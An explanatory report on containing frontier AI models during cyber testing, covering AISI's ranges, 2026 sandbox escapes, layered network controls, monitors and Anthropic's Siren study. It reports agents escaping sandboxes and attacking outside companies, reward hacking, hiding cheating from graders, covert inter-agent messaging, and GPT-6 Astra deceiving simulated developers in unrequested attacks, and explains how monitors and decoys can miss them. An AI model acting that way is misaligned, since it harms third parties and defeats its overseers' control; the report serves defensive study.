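AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can sustain a long attack in which each step depends on earlier ones, which separate exercises do not show. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must explore it and take it over completely, which involves 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

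AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a later version, which finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, which the earlier version had never done.

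Developers test models while still training them, so an improvement like the one between these two versions could let a model escape a sandbox that contained an earlier version. Developers therefore need to reassess the sandbox during training, not only when they start on a new model.

The Last Ones has no active defenders, lacks many of the security tools a real organisation would have, and does not penalise the agent for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

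These omissions make the range a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended company, but it is more like some test environments. An agent under test, like one in the range, starts on a machine inside somebody's network. At OpenAI, in the week after staff let the June run continue, the agents met about as much resistance from defenders as they would have in AISI's range.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and its designers did not plan a route for an attacker. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity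 test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
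| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault cut short one more run) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range, at a cost of $168. The five hours cited in many headlines was its fastest run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models solved the range in every completed run, but the newer one needed little more than a third of the time. A similar speed-up outside a sandbox would reduce a test's time margin.

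The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. However, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have helped the models do more.

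Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also sees no evidence in it that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

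A mistake in the network settings also gave the models an advantage AISI had not planned, by letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside such a network, but it is less clear whether they could have got in.

AISI built the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, yet it still contained an unintended opening. Sandboxes that get less attention probably have some too. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it ran every attempt with the internet off, so this opening could only distort the result.

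### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was OpenAI's first model at this level; it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

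A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find zero-days in many well-protected and important real systems and develop working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during that test. In the expert assessments, it discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working attacks on both.

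Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved, finding that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." AISI's later results nevertheless support the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as hardened, since attacking a very well-protected browser is different from attacking a company whose security staff are watching.

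The rating directly affects testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, when capability evaluations take place, even if it plans no release. In August, OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

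Critical is too high a threshold for containment, however, because a developer that waits for that rating before strengthening its test environments will act too late. None of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were rated Critical, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Agents running on less capable models had already found zero-days in the package store, which was one commercial product rather than "many hardened real-world critical systems".

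### What the scores imply for a sandbox

A model's score on a hacking test doesn't measure how often it would break out of a sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, yet some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on it. Those agents had help from hundreds of others, and a score from separate runs doesn't account for such help. Anyone who had concluded from Sol's failures that a sandbox would hold it would have been wrong.

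Direct evidence about breakouts is much scarcer. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it called the first benchmark to systematically measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. The next month, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview left a sandbox after testers asked it to. That one success proves that a breakout was possible, but not how often models succeed. A benchmark can measure that rate only for the sandboxes it includes, and a developer's own may be stronger or weaker.

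The 80% threshold in AISI's time horizons is also much too strict for judging containment. It suits someone who wants to know what a model can do reliably, but a tester needs to know what the model might do once in a thousand runs. If an agent's method of breaking out worked in only 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of breaking out at least once in 100 attempts. A model could therefore escape a sandbox even when doing so requires tasks much longer than its 80% time horizon.

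These trends matter little where there is an open path, since basic methods were enough in Anthropic's incidents. Once testers have closed the open paths in an environment, they do not have to close them again each time the time horizon doubles.

The growth rate of time horizons matters for controls that have to withstand an attack. Suppose a sandbox would hold until time horizons are four times as long as they are now. This is a large simplification, since nobody has shown how a time horizon translates into an ability to break out. If time horizons double every 8 months, the sandbox would last 16 months. If they double every 4.7 months, it would last a little over nine, and a yearly review would come too late. It would fail even sooner if Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked the start of a faster trend.

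Models may also be improving unevenly, in a way that helps testers. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly better at evading detection. If this pattern holds more widely, monitoring may become less effective more slowly than isolation does, though the finding comes from one company's exercises.

Containment will also become a problem for many more organisations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. They will also be cheap to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the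 strongest open model it had tested, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. A university group or small company will then be able to test such a model with the safeguards removed, in whatever sandbox it has.

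## What does stronger containment consist of?

Stronger containment means adding protections that still work if another fails. These can keep an agent inside its test environment, confirm before a run that the barriers are in place, or detect a breach and stop the run. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced such changes in August 2026, though OpenAI was still developing several of its measures at the time. Most of what outsiders know about the changes comes from these organisations.

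### Virtual machines instead of containers

On 19 July, agents at OpenAI escaped from a container to its host machine by exploiting a recently published flaw in the kernel the two shared. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Anthropic has moved its high-risk hacking tests to what it calls "more robust isolation".

The main drawbacks of stronger containment are slower speed and greater use of computing resources. Micro virtual machines, which OpenAI made compulsory after 20 July, reduce both by imitating only the few parts of a computer that the task needs.

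Virtual machines address only part of the July failure, since the agents reached the internet through the package store. An agent that has taken control of its virtual machine can also change any network rule the machine applies, so testers have to enforce the important rules outside the machine.

### Two layers of network control

OpenAI's plan puts one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the cluster that runs the sandboxes. If an agent defeats the inner controls, or someone misconfigures them, the outer ones should still block the connection. This works only if the two layers do not share a cause of failure, such as the same mistaken instructions.

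Containment also depends on whether the network blocks or allows traffic by default. As part of security work that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. If testers forget to allow a connection the agent needs, a download fails and so does the test, which people notice. If traffic were allowed by default and testers forgot to block it, the agent would stay connected and nothing would appear to be wrong. Blocking by default is less convenient because researchers have to request access to each destination they need.

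Mistakes of this kind predate current models. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports that in 2019 a misconfigured firewall let a prototype agent built by the security company Horizon3.ai leave a founder's home network and start scanning other systems.

An agent may also try to change the network itself. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services and used them to open new routes from the internet, which may have exposed part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop workloads and their supporting services from changing their own network boundaries.

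### Shared services and credentials

Restricting an agent's network access does little if the agent can still connect to a service that can itself reach the internet. Besides removing the package store from its research environment, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. Without the package store, testers have to install in advance any software an agent will need, and the agent may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability if it needs something they didn't expect.

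OpenAI has kept one service of this kind, a cache of web pages. High-risk workloads may still use it where a particular workflow requires it, and other research workloads can get permission to fetch live pages through it. In May, agents misused the cache to reach Hugging Face. The controls are tighter now, but agents can still reach a program with an outside connection, so the safety of outsiders depends partly on how well that program withstands attack.

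Anthropic's rule for outside testers is stricter. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model's API, which the test software uses to send text to the model and receive its replies. Testers must also keep the API keys outside the sandbox, where the agent can't copy them.

Giving each run its own credentials limits what an agent can do with them and lets staff trace an action to the run responsible. After OpenAI's July repair, new workloads no longer had the shared credential, but the rebuilt store still accepted some requests from users who had not logged in, and agents were soon exchanging messages through it again. Services therefore also need to refuse anonymous requests. Testers also have to wipe storage after every run so that agents cannot reuse keys left by earlier ones. Wiping storage makes it harder to resume an interrupted run, and separate credentials require software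 that can issue and cancel thousands of them.

### Full disconnection

The most thorough form of prevention is an air gap, in which no cable or wireless link connects the test to any outside network. This removes both open paths and routes through a vulnerable service. Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's rules go this far.

The main obstacle to disconnecting a test completely is that the model usually runs elsewhere, so the developer would have to put a copy of the weights on the isolated network. Outside testers normally have the weights only for open-weight models, and a developer would be reluctant to hand over any others. The weights would also be near an agent whose task is to break into computer systems, although the developer could keep them on a separate machine that accepts only text. Staff would have to carry in every software package, and any live monitor based on another AI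 model would have to run on the isolated network too.

A large developer could bear these costs for hacking tests of its most capable models, but an air gap would not suit tasks that require live web research.

### Checking the barriers before a run

The simplest check, trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, could have exposed the fault in Irregular's tests. A thorough check also covers indirect routes by listing every service the agent can reach and everything those services can reach.

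Testers have to repeat the check because environments change. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap in containment. The company is adding automatic probes to test regularly whether its controls still work. Such probes could also detect tools that have broken unnoticed, such as the abort command in Anthropic's January incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI models to attack their own test environments, because checking settings cannot reveal an unknown flaw. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model first examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely. The environment has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

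Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a sandbox is secure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed in July. A trial may miss a flaw because it involves far fewer attempts than the real runs. Suppose an agent escapes in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, and attempts are independent. A trial of 100 attempts would miss the flaw about 90% of the time, but 10,000 real runs would almost certainly find it. Anthropic recommends lengthy trials because testers often run an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times. These trials use a lot of computing power and delay the evaluation.

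Anthropic has also scanned the records of its recent internal evaluations. Where it had used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. At Anthropic, at least, configuration mistakes seem to be more common than breakouts, and they are easier to check for.

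Outside suppliers need separate checks. Before the July incidents, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, advance testing, scope and live monitoring.

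A supplier's promise that its tests are isolated protects a developer less than an inspection does. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so Irregular could have made that promise in good faith and still been wrong. A developer can instead run the connection check from inside the supplier's environment before letting a model in.

### Network alerts and decoys

OpenAI is adding alerts for attempts to get around its network restrictions, along with detectors for intrusions, stolen data leaving the network and unusual volumes of traffic. Such alerts work best where isolation is strict, because in a sealed test a single outside connection shows that something has gone wrong. AISI's agents had permission to be online, so an ordinary connection did not indicate a problem.

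Decoys, such as false credentials or a machine with no real purpose, give a clear signal because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. OpenAI's plan includes "deception-based tripwires" of this sort. But in a hacking test, agents are supposed to look for credentials and break into machines, so a decoy inside the exercise would set off constant false alarms. Testers have to place decoys outside the exercise, for example among the systems that run the test. Decoys take little effort to set up, but they only detect agents that happen to come across them.

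### Reading what the agent does and writes

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning along with the record of the agent's actions. In July the agents' reasoning was often frank, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but did not run them on the July tests. It now requires them for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all work in which a model of Astra's class uses tools.

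A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a problem that develops over hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured. It restored limited access after making changes that included monitoring entire runs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's monitoring also includes classifiers that read a model's internal activity and automated investigators that work in several stages.

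Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show that a model's written reasoning can either help a monitor or mislead it. One monitor, which reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about being in a simulation, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. With the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had noticed. It would be safer to review each run twice, with the reasoning and without it, and to act on an alarm from either review. OpenAI reports that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor, which makes the record of actions more important.

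Anthropic's new live monitor looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's tests of a different classifier suggest that ending the task matters. This classifier, from the company's coding product, blocks individual actions but lets the agent continue. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but in a few replays the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. It would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions and only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be so low because the run looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow.

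A monitor for a hacking test has to allow attacks on the target and stop the same attacks on anyone else. The classifiers that protect Anthropic's released models do not help with this. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents the company tested, including many from before the agent reached the internet.

Anthropic therefore asks testers to describe the scope of the exercise to the monitor, but their description may be incomplete. OpenAI reports that AISI's July prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. A monitor working from that prompt would have had no instruction on whether an agent was allowed to open a GitHub account.

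Monitoring is even harder in training, because a model may learn to hide behaviour that lowers its reward. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

### Stopping one run or all of them

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI relies on people to meet its 30-minute targets for notifying staff and then for ruling out a false alarm, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. eWeek writes that a process is "immediately halted" if staff cannot rule out a false alarm in time, but under the rule OpenAI published in August, staff have to halt it themselves. The company was then working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and it described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as the end goal.

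The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test run. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alarm was false, even though the network scan that triggered it really happened. If OpenAI counts an alarm as false whenever the activity came from an authorised test, staff could make the same decision again.

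Staff may also need to stop many runs at once, including some they have not yet connected with the problem. On 20 July, the day after the alert, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. Halting evaluations this way also means losing results from harmless tests, and the tools can reach only the runs that the company has recorded correctly.

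### How long breaches went unnoticed

| Incident | Activity began | Discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January run | January | August | A search of old records |
| Anthropic, other three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | A search of old records |
| OpenAI, July internet access | 8 July | 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual traffic |

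Anthropic took longest, at about three months for the earliest incident it reported in July and at least six months for the January run. Its usual reviews took place after the runs had ended, so they would have been too late to prevent harm even if they had found the incidents.

OpenAI's agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert that led to a shutdown. But staff had seen signs of earlier access in late May, about 40 days before OpenAI took the package store offline. A better detector would not have helped much in those weeks, because the staff who saw the signs did not stop the access.

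AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, but by then the activity had gone on for up to four days. AISI says real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is introducing such monitoring. Its response was the fastest in this group, but the alert came on a Tuesday morning, and a small team might respond more slowly at night.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the July agents?

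OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI says that for its investigation it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the types of behaviour in this incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, the July records are an easy test for it.

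The alarm would also have come late. The agents had been on the internet for a little over three days when they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face, so an alarm only slightly more than a day before that would have come about two days after they got out. By then, on the morning of 9 July, agents had already broken into the application of Modal's customer.

In OpenAI's later replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Those timings fit the escape late on 9 July better than the one on 8 July. If OpenAI meant the 9 July escape, the alarm would again have come too late for the Modal customer.

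### What the changes cost, and who can afford them

The most visible drawback of stronger containment so far is delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI said the work came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

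Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. Part of this time went on catching up, which only has to be done once, but checks before every run and false alarms will continue to take time.

Smaller testers can get some guidance from the lessons AISI offers other evaluators. AISI recommends tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and assuming that a capable model may go beyond its task. In its sandboxing guidelines, it advises fitting the sandbox to each evaluation's design. In AISI's words, "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." AISI drew these lessons from its own failure, so they are good evidence of what goes wrong, but it has not yet shown that the remedies work.

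Security companies give similar advice. Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai and Evan Peña of Armadin told Axios that organisations should treat agents like insider threats, limiting their permissions and logging everything they do on a network. Both companies work on AI agents for security and may benefit from concern about them, but the advice is ordinary security practice. Armadin has also had an agent try to break out of its virtual machine during a basic exercise, because it reasoned that the flag it was looking for might be on the system behind it.

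A university group has the resources to block all traffic by default, check the connections before each batch of runs and use a script that ends a run at the first unexpected connection. It can't keep staff on call around the clock, so an automatic stop matters even more there than at OpenAI. It probably also can't pay for a frontier model to attack its sandbox for days, which would leave it with little protection against undiscovered flaws.

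## Can a model's own restraint serve as a barrier?

Testers cannot expect to find every flaw in a sandbox, and models are getting better at finding the ones that testers miss. Some researchers therefore want to train models not to escape even when they find a way out. Darya Kaviani, a researcher at Anthropic, expects models to keep finding zero-days however much companies strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). If she is right, repairs alone will never make a sandbox safe, and its safety will depend heavily on what an agent does when it finds a flaw.

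A model's restraint can work even when nobody knows where the flaw is. A firewall rule covers the routes its designer thought of, but a model that reliably stays within scope would also leave unknown routes alone. The models in the 2026 incidents were not that reliable. For example, of the three Claude models in Anthropic's July report, one stopped after recognising a real company and another carried on.

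### Anthropic's Siren study

On 24 November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether an agent will leave its sandbox when leaving is easy. Kaviani and her colleague Oscar O'Rahilly built 26 sandboxes with five common tools, including Docker, which runs containers. They gave each sandbox a configuration mistake or a flaw that was easy to find. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* explains that they wanted to measure only whether Claude chose to exploit it. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, by contrast, measures whether a model can escape.

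An agent that escaped the first sandbox landed in a second one with no connection to the real world, so the researchers could watch it break the rules without putting anyone at risk. Trajectory Labs had failed to do this in its first experiment with Epoch AI's website.

Each agent received a routine maintenance task, and some of the tasks were impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Outside it, the researchers had placed something useful, such as a login credential, a file or an imitation web service. They added instructions to search everywhere or reminders that the work was urgent, but removed any wording that gave permission to leave. They tested six Claude models in more than 1,700 of these scenarios, without the safeguards of the released products.

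### Going outside and misusing what is there

The four newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach something there, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios. Misuse here means a use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The rate was much higher for the two older models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this.

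The newest models left the sandbox, or tried to, in a fifth to a third of scenarios. Some news reports mistake the misuse rate for the rate at which models left the sandbox. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* says that the 5.5 models got out 0.6 to 1.6% of the time and that the problem has practically disappeared. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) makes the same mistake.

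Head Topics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that Anthropic also counted how often an agent used what it found, whether or not the use was improper. An agent can therefore count as having gone outside, and even as having used something there, without counting as having misused it.

The higher figure matters more for containment than it may seem, because even an agent that only looks around has shown that it will go beyond its sandbox. On the real internet, looking around can mean scanning other people's machines, as Anthropic's research model did according to July's account. The lower figure better indicates how often an agent would go on to do damage.

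Neither figure is an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately made the sandboxes easy to leave. The scenarios also involved maintenance work. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to break into machines, so it has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. That is probably harder than recognising that a password outside the workspace is off limits.

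The researchers removed parts of the tempting text to see which mattered. They think requests to search more widely and wording about permissions may have drawn agents outside. This is a problem for hacking tests, because their prompts naturally encourage a thorough search.

### Rules, reporting tools and action checks

Anthropic next tried to strengthen the models' restraint without retraining them, by describing the sandbox in the agent's instructions and adding six rules. One rule prohibits reading files on the host machine outside the workspace, and another requires the agent to stop and notify someone if the task needs access it hasn't received. With these instructions, the models went outside 68 to 96% less often. The rate fell to about 2% or less for the newest models, but Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. If these figures cover the same scenarios, Mythos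 5 must have gone outside in roughly three-quarters or more of them without the rules.

The researchers also gave the agents a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox. This lowered the share of scenarios in which agents went outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool let an agent see whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the newest models went outside in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios, so the written rules seem to have had the larger effect. But reporting, unlike obedience alone, lets the testers learn of the flaw and repair it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani say the agent worth building is one that finds such a flaw, stays inside and reports it.

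For the last measure, Anthropic used the automatic mode of Claude Code, its coding product, in which a classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misuse, the classifier blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96 to 100% of cases. That result is probably too high, because they had tuned the classifier on those same episodes. The replays also covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including those that read files, bypass this check.

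With all three measures in place, misuse fell to zero for five of the models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. However, two models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have finished without leaving. A similar loss in a capability evaluation would make the model look weaker than it is.

A result of zero, even in a large test, also does not rule out failures. Even if each model had faced all 1,700 scenarios independently, zero cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.18%, or 18 cases in 10,000 runs. Clubic reports that Anthropic still considers it necessary to configure and repair the sandbox properly, because these measures only make an escape less likely.

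### Did the models suspect a test?

The main doubt about Siren is that many of the agents may have suspected a trap. In 43 to 67% of scenarios, the four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older models. The models that behaved best were also the most suspicious, and the researchers do not know whether the models' caution came from suspicion or training.

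Some evidence suggests that training led to the improvement. Anthropic had added examples of good conduct to its training data and used special scenarios in reinforcement learning, which O'Rahilly thinks could be a main reason for the improvement. Mythos 5.2 used resources outside the sandbox less as reinforcement learning progressed. However, the model may also have suspected that it was being tested, because the same training could have taught it to recognise this kind of scenario.

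O'Rahilly also says other experiments at Anthropic suggest that Claude may follow restrictions better when it believes a situation is real, in which case Siren would overstate the danger. Mythos 5 is a counterexample, at least in hacking tests. After its July incident, AISI replayed the agent's attack on a real open-source project from a standard summary of what the agent had done so far, repeatedly editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall.

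Testers would learn more by comparing each model's behaviour in scenarios where it mentions a test with its behaviour in scenarios where it doesn't. If it misuses the bait less often when it mentions a test, suspicion probably explains some of its good conduct. The comparison would be imperfect because a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and harder scenarios may provoke both more suspicion and more misuse. Building a sandbox that an agent won't recognise is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its research sandboxes had identified AISI by name despite the organisation's initial countermeasures.

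### Why restraint failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's review of the training behind its July models shows how a developer can unintentionally weaken a model's restraint. If a model earns a reward by an unintended method, which researchers call reward hacking, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use that method again.

OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Instead, the agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to access the library directly, copied it into its answer and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no function for this. It searched its environment, made itself administrator to change the time, and also received a reward.

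Both agents learned through reward to take control of something else when the proper tools did not work, although neither task was a hacking exercise and neither agent harmed an outsider. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says unstable equipment and small configuration mistakes make it hard to ensure that every problem in such large training runs has a legitimate solution.

OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed their surroundings more as training went on. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders, but the attempts OpenAI observed did not alter the records that its graders and monitors use.

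Training also taught the agents to cooperate in ways OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to other channels. In rare cases, agents left notes in shared systems, and other agents found the notes and concluded that other agents were present. In the training run that OpenAI studied, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

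The models also rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and they turned to forbidden methods more often as a run continued. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. A stronger model may be able to solve some of the 198, but an agent that keeps failing has the same reason to try other methods whether or not the task is possible.

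This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not proved it. The company reviewed the training with the incident in mind, and the evidence of increased probing comes from part of a single run. OpenAI could test the explanation by training two copies of a small model, one with the faulty tasks and one without, and comparing how often each exceeds its scope in a sealed environment.

OpenAI plans to include more material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties early in training. During reinforcement learning, it plans to discourage unsafe behaviour with reward models, which score a model's conduct. It will also set thresholds for intervening in a training run when a model misbehaves. The plan rightly covers models that OpenAI never intends to release, since one of those was responsible for most of the July attack.

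### The effect of production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its scope during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of an OpenAI product. OpenAI reports this result once for ChatGPT and once for Codex, its coding product, whose instructions tell the model to stay within bounds.

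The drop fits Anthropic's finding that written rules greatly reduce attempts to leave. It also suggests that OpenAI gave up protection needlessly when it ran the July tests with generic instructions, since a rule about scope still lets a model attack its assigned target. But "over 100 times" may describe the best case, and OpenAI changed the supporting software along with the instructions, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

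### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation

OpenAI says it improved alignment in GPT-6 Astra at every stage of training. Its system card for the model says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600 and one in 740.

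AISI's simulation, published on 28 September, had the opposite result. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking exercise and let it continue in an environment without internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In these attacks, Astra invented identities, deceived simulated developers and used false accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

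AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Written rules worked less well here than Anthropic reported for its newest models, though Siren's tasks were much less adversarial.

Astra often asked permission before attacking, which was a sign of restraint that the two older models never showed. Nobody was there to answer, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A refusal might have stopped some of the attacks, and testers can easily set the automatic reply to "no".

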